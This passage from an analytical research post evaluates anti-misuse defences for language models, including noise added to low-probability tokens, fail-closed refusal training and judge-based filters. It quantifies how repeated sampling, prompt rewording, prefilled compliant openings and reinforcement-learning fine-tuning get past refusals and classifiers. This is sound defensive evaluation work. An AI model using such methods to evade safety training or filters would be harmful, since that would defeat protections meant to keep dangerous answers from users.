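These results are encouraging for the method as a whole, but we can learn little from them about the noise. Feng and colleagues do not report harmless-task scores for an unattacked model trained without the Token Noiser, so we cannot separate its effect on those scores from that of the entropy training. The maths tests also used greedy decoding, so noise could have leaked into the model's answers to harmless questions and taken up 10% of the probability at every step without changing the scores, as long as the right token still ranked first.

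The creativity test is more relevant, because creative writing has many steps where a wide range of words would do. Feng and colleagues used the part of the CreativityPrism benchmark that adapts the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. It scores answers for elaboration, flexibility, fluency (here, a measure of creative thinking) and originality. With the defence, the 7B model's score rose from 4.38 to 4.39 for elaboration, and fell from 4.20 to 4.16 for flexibility, from 4.08 to 4.00 for fluency and from 3.83 to 3.82 for originality. The largest change on any of the three models was a fall of 0.09. Feng and colleagues do not state how they sampled these answers, and if they used truncation, it would have hidden any noise in the tail.

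They also compared the entropy of the two 7B models on the creative prompts and found that the distributions closely matched. This comparison can detect noise in the models' probabilities even when none appears in the text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's, moving 1% of the probability to a uniform tail would raise the entropy by about 0.17 at each step, which would probably have been visible. Moving 0.1% would raise it by only about 0.02, which would be hard to see in a plot, but 39% of 500-token answers would still contain a junk token under plain sampling.

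The noise reduces usefulness most clearly on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones. The 7B model answered 96.0% of the safe prompts with the noise, down from 98.4%, so its failures rose two and a half times, from 1.6% to 4.0%. On Ministral, failures doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%. Ordinary requests seldom look this suspicious, so most users would notice less of a difference. The noise also reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the 7B model answered from 30% to 9.5%. With RepNoise, by comparison, the same model answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts.

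### What happens to the refusals

The noise should be easiest to see in refusals, because training adds it there. If a model has learned the Token Noiser's target exactly, about 18% of 20-token refusals sampled without truncation would contain at least one random token (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Feng and colleagues argue that the noise has minimal effect on sampling because it touches only low-probability tokens. As evidence, they print the defended model's replies to four harmful questions, all of which are free of noise. But the replies total only roughly 110 tokens, and a model that had learned the target distribution exactly would still produce four clean replies about a third of the time. They don't give the sampling settings for these examples, and the truncation they used in their harmfulness tests would have hidden the noise. A few hundred refusals sampled without truncation would show how much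 noise the model has learned.

A random word in a refusal doesn't matter to most users, but the same four examples show another loss that none of the benchmarks measures. The original Qwen model explained why it was refusing, and when asked about a lethal dose of a poison, it also advised contacting the emergency services. The defended model gave nearly the same stock reply each time, an apology followed by an offer to help with something else. For someone in danger, the missing advice to call for help may have been the most useful part of the answer. The likely cause is the entropy training rather than the noise, because the next word in a stock sentence is very easy to predict.

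## Does it stop an attacker who can sample repeatedly?

Adding noise to low-probability tokens can make each attempt at a harmful answer less likely to succeed, but it does not limit the number of attempts. An attacker who needs only one successful answer can often make up for the noise by sampling more answers. The noise protects better against an attacker who has to learn from those answers, as in Harmful-RL.

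### How many draws it takes

Let p be the chance that one draw gives the attacker a usable answer. If the draws are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Setting this equal to a target S and solving for N gives

N = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − S) / p

If each sample independently succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. A defence that cuts p by a factor of c therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about c.

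| Chance per draw (p) | Success within 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.074% | 52% | about 4,050 |
| 0.01% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1% | about 300,000 |

The two middle rows show how Gaussian noise could help the attacker. At σ = 2, it multiplies the average probability of a low-probability token by about 7.4, as calculated earlier. Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of 0.0001 and always leads to a usable answer. The noise raises that probability to 0.00074, and the attacker's chance of getting at least one usable answer in 1,000 draws rises from about 10% to 52%.

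By contrast, flattening the tail makes repeated sampling less effective. In the toy model with 50,000 tail tokens, it cuts the chance of opening with "Sure" from 1 in 210 to 1 in 7 million, so an attacker would need about 21 million draws instead of 636 for a 95% chance of getting that opening at least once. But other tokens could also open a compliant answer. If 100 of the 50,000 could, the attacker would need about 214,000 draws. Most failed draws are short refusals. At 30 tokens each, they would total about 6.4 million tokens, which anyone running a small model on their own hardware could generate.

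Truncation can protect against repeated sampling better than noise can. If it removes every compliant opening, as in the earlier top-p example, an attacker can't get one by sampling more.

Increasing the number of attempts an attacker needs also matters more when the provider monitors them. Suppose each attempt on a hosted model succeeds with probability p, and the provider has a probability d of noticing each failed attempt and closing the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught is then roughly p / (p + d). If p and d are both 0.1%, that chance is 50%. Cutting p by a factor of 100 reduces it to about 1%, so even a defence that only multiplies the number of attempts needed could be worth having on a monitored service. This doesn't apply to an attacker who has the weights, because they can run the model without the provider seeing their attempts.

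### Long answers and retries

The defence looks stronger if a harmful answer is useless unless every token is right. If each token has a chance e of being junk, as in the earlier calculation, the share of clean answers shrinks exponentially with length, so the number of full answers an attacker must sample to get a clean one grows exponentially.

| Length of answer | Draws for a 95% chance, e = 0.1% | Same, e = 1% |
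|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2 | 7 |
| 500 tokens | 4 | 455 |
| 1,000 tokens | 7 | about 69,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 21 | about 1.6 billion |

At e = 1%, only 0.66% of 500-token answers are clean, which is why the attacker needs 455 samples. About every 230 additional tokens multiply that number by ten. At e = 0.1%, the same defence is only a nuisance. Nobody seems to have measured e in the harmful answers of a model with randomised low-probability tokens. The Token Noiser's 1% is a target for refusals, so it can't be used as an estimate of e for harmful answers.

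The exponential growth also depends on the attacker discarding every imperfect answer. A 500-token answer at e = 1% contains five junk tokens on average, and about 62% of answers contain five or fewer. An attacker who could tolerate five would need four draws, instead of 455, for a 95% chance of a usable answer, as long as the model recovered after each junk token. A person or another program can then repair the text.

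If an attacker can keep good partial output, the number of draws needed grows only in proportion to the answer's length. Ten clean 50-token passages would take about 17 short draws on average, compared with about 152 full-length draws for one clean 500-token answer.

Nonsense is also easy to recognise, so the noise adds little work for an attacker sorting good answers from bad ones. Plausible but wrong answers would be harder to sort, because the attacker would need to know the subject or test the instructions.

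### What repeated sampling finds

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports the results of drawing 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests at temperature 1, without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 (8B) gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 draws. Across the models in the study, the number of requests that got a harmful answer rose by a factor of 6 to 60. More draws could also change which model looked safer. A Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but no longer did after 1,000 draws per request.

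Repeated sampling produces more false successes as well as more real ones, because the judge makes errors. If a judge wrongly labelled one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would show at least one false success after 10,000 draws. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 unchanged requests, each sampled 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to one automated judge, 80% according to another and 50% according to a third, compared with about 42% on manual inspection.

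As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns, we can't determine p from these figures. A result of 42% after 100 draws could mean that every request has a p of about 0.54%, in which case nearly all of them would succeed within 1,000 draws. Or 21 of the 50 requests could always succeed and the other 29 never, in which case more draws would not help.

The average p can mislead for the same reason. If p is 1% for every request, the attacker succeeds on 63% of requests within 100 draws. If p is 10% for one request in ten and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but the attacker can succeed on only 10% of requests, however many draws they take. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) estimated p for each prompt and found that the values varied much more at higher temperatures, while their average changed little except at the highest temperatures. It also objects to comparing the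 best of 392 answers under one attack with a single answer under another, because extra draws alone can raise an attack's success rate.

Differences in p between requests would explain why extra draws bring diminishing returns. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), much of the increase in success came from moving from a small to a moderate number of draws, as would happen if the most vulnerable requests succeeded early. The study concludes that moderate sampling is often enough to find the harmful behaviour likely to matter in practice. But it could miss the rare failures that a patient attacker would look for, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found with thousands of draws.

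### Lower odds or fewer vulnerable requests

Against repeated sampling, a defence helps much more by reducing the number of requests with any realistic chance of success than by lowering the chance that a single sample succeeds for every request.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) presents a defence that seems to do this. It builds on the finding that removing a single direction from a model's internal activations is often enough to stop it refusing. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open, because a partial failure ends in compliance. Their training finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and teaches the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time, so that the model learns several separate ways to refuse. On Llama 3 (8B), removing all ten directions after training raised the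 attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% when the training had removed just the latest direction in each round.

They then tested two models with a repeated-sampling attack that makes small random changes to the prompt each time it samples an answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to return to a refusal after the start of a harmful answer. CAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to the prompt's embeddings. DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction at random places in the model during training.

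| Defence | Llama 2 (7B), 1,200 draws | Llama 2, 7,200 draws | Gemma 2 (2B), 1,200 draws | Gemma 2, 7,200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 98.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 40.7 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| CAT | 17.3 | 22.0 | 32.9 | 48.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.6 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Fail-closed training | 8.4 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

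All the figures at 7,200 draws are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 requests. The difference between 8% and 12% on Gemma 2 would then be two requests, too few to rank the best defences.

If every request had the same p, the attack success rate on the fail-closed Llama 2 model would have risen from 8.4% at 1,200 draws to about 41% at 7,200, but it reached only 14.0%. Most of the remaining requests must have been much harder to break than those broken in the first 1,200 draws. For DeepRefusal on Gemma 2, the same calculation predicts 7.5%, close to the measured 8.0%. The attack success rate there was still rising almost in proportion to the budget, so more draws would probably have broken more requests.

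Fail-closed training therefore did more than modestly increase the number of draws an attacker needs. Attacks on the undefended Llama 2 model succeeded for 91.4% of requests within 1,200 draws, while attacks on the defended one failed for 86% of requests even with six times as many draws. But the training also made the models answer fewer harmless XSTest prompts. The share answered fell from 72% to 46% on Llama 2, and from 98% to 88% on Gemma 2 (2B).

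The protection also depends on the model generating the opening of its answer itself. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the fail-closed version of Llama 3 (8B) still gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests. The rate was at most 5.5% for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 (14B).

### When the defence itself is random

Randomness inside a defence can give a persistent attacker extra chances to get past it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied defences that use a language model to judge whether a request is harmful in *Depth, Not Breadth*. In SAGE, the protected model judges the request and answers it in a single generation, so each new sample includes a new verdict. SelfDefend uses a separate model that runs at temperature zero, which should judge the same request the same way each time.

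The attack disguised each of 100 harmful requests and sent the same disguised version 100 times. It ran first with the protected model at temperature 1, then at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the model's output. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer at each temperature.

| Model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend | Net effect, SAGE | Net effect, SelfDefend |
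|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 | +59 | +25 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 | +76 | −5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 | +82 | +8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 | +29 | +2 |

The net effect is the percentage fall in the count with the defence minus the percentage fall without it. With SAGE on Llama 3.1, the count fell from 59 to 16, or by 73%. Without a defence, it fell from 96 to 83, or by 14%, so the net effect is 59 percentage points. A high figure means that the attack relied on randomness more with the defence than without it.

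This does not measure how well a defence works. On Gemma 2, SAGE's +76 comes from a fall of only 12 requests, while the undefended model's count fell by 23. At temperature 1, SAGE let fewer requests through than SelfDefend on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The evidence for a difference between the two defences is weak on the 70B model, where the 95% interval includes zero, but the intervals for the three smaller models support the conclusion that the attack relied more on randomness against SAGE than against SelfDefend.

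A third defence, LLM Self Defense, also uses the protected model as the judge but asks for its verdict in a separate call. Its net effects on the three smaller models were +38, +23 and +8, all lower than SAGE's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the safety check separate from answer generation.

A method that blocks more individual attempts can still fail on more requests when an attacker samples repeatedly. On Gemma 2, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, SAGE had failed on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10. SAGE's roughly 20 failures were spread thinly over its 12 requests. Llama Guard had roughly 440 failures, about 44 for each of its 10 requests, and blocked the other 90 requests every time. However, a classifier with a fixed verdict is vulnerable to an attacker who varies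 the wording. On Llama 3.1, rewording raised the number of requests that got past Llama Guard and produced a harmful answer from 13 to 57.

A defence that mainly lowers the odds of each attempt can still fail against repeated sampling. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, SemanticSmooth, which rewords a request five times and takes a vote, cut the success rate of a single attempt by about a third, but reduced the number of requests broken within 100 attempts by only two and four, respectively. The test also favoured SemanticSmooth by showing the defence's internal judge the undisguised request. On Gemma 2, however, the number of broken requests fell from 97 to 54.

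Adding fresh noise to the tail at each step has the same drawback as a random verdict, because every retry gets a new arrangement of the unlikely tokens. With the keyed noise described earlier, an exact retry would get the same arrangement, but the attacker could still get a different one by rewording the prompt.

Not every success in these tests would be useful to an attacker. In an earlier round of the experiment, SAGE failed on 67 of the 100 requests on Llama 3.1, but only 24 requests produced an answer with operationally useful details. On Gemma 2, it failed on 15 requests, and only one produced such an answer.

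### Greedy decoding still varies

Answers vary slightly even with greedy decoding, which should remove the benefit of retrying by always giving the same answer to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts with greedy decoding, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. The differing responses typically matched the originals for about 450 characters, then diverged but remained coherent.

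The variation comes from how the hardware does arithmetic. A server processes several prompts in a batch, and the makeup of the batch can slightly change the logits. If the top two tokens are almost tied, that change can decide which one ranks first.

The 6.3% includes any change in the text, so the share of responses that switched from refusing to complying may be far smaller. Adding noise only to low-probability tokens would not prevent these switches, because the near-ties are between high-probability tokens. Training the model to give the refusal token nearly all the probability would prevent them, because no other token would be close to it.

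*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers for each prompt and classed about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0 as failures. Some prompts may fail every time, so the figure does not show how much an attacker would gain by retrying.

Graders can be inconsistent too. The model that Alotaibi and Ahmed used to grade answers also ran at temperature zero, but it changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of repeated pairs. If an experiment counts a request as broken after a single success, some of that inconsistency will show up as extra successes.

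### Reinforcement learning as a sampling budget

Harmful-RL also uses repeated sampling, but the attacker updates the model after each batch. Feng and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 32 questions per step, or 128 responses per step and 12,800 over the attack's 100 steps. The model can learn to comply only if some of these responses earn a higher reward than others.

Noise could interfere with repeated sampling, as an invented example shows. A refusal token has 99% of the probability at the first position, ten tokens that could open a compliant answer share 0.09%, and 9,990 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.91%. Over 12,800 draws, a compliant opening would appear about 12 times. If the noise makes all 10,000 low-probability tokens equally likely, the ten compliant tokens share only 0.001%, and the expected number of appearances falls to 0.13. The chance of seeing at least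 one is then about 12%.

A single appearance can have a large effect. Under GRPO's scoring rule, if one of K rollouts scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful one gets an adjusted score, or advantage, of

(1 − 1/K) / √((1/K)(1 − 1/K)) = √(K − 1)

With four rollouts, this is 1.73, however unlikely the answer was. The update makes similar answers more likely, so later batches should contain more of them. But four identical refusals don't change the model, so making compliant openings rare delays the start of learning. In the example, the average wait for the first compliant opening rises from about 9 steps to about 780.

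The case for a flattened tail is strongest against an attacker who uses reinforcement learning. This attacker needs enough good answers to change the model's behaviour, whereas someone using a chat model can stop after finding one. Each training step takes more compute than generating text alone. Nonsense from the tail could also replace the answers the attacker wanted to reward, because the rollouts were sampled without truncation.

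The calculation also fits the earlier ablation results. Entropy training shrinks the whole tail, so compliant openings should already be rare without the noise, and the noise made little difference to the Harmful Scores under the ordinary attack. The reverse entropy attack enlarges the tail. If the tail in the example grew from 1% to 50% of the probability and kept its original order, compliant openings would appear about six times per step, compared with about once every 16 steps if the tail were flat. In the experiment, the model resisted this attack only when it had been trained with the noise.

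The protection has limits even here. A wait of 780 steps would last only about six and a half hours at the speed of the original attack on the 7B model. An attacker could also benefit if p varies between questions. All the questions update the same weights, so if a few already produce harmful answers, what the model learns from those can carry over to the rest. This may partly explain why role-play requests worked better against TokenBuncher than plainly worded ones. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the wait because it supplies the harmful answers directly.

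### The missing test

Feng and colleagues report no test that draws many answers to the same request from the defended model after training. Their closest tests changed the attack, using higher temperatures, larger groups of rollouts or 500 steps, and the Harmful Scores stayed below 4%. The larger groups did not increase the number of draws because, to save memory, the researchers halved the number of questions when they doubled the number of rollouts per question. Each step still had 128 draws. Only the 500-step attack used more draws, 64,000 in total. In the three-group example, that many draws would give about a 47% chance of seeing at least one compliant opening.

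Despite its low scores before the attack, the defended 7B model could be vulnerable to repeated sampling. It gave no harmful answers to the 713 requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If it answered each request once, as the reported percentages suggest, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average chance of up to about 0.42% that an answer is harmful. If the chance were 0.42% for every request, an attacker who drew 1,000 answers to any one of them would get at least one harmful answer more than 98% of the time.
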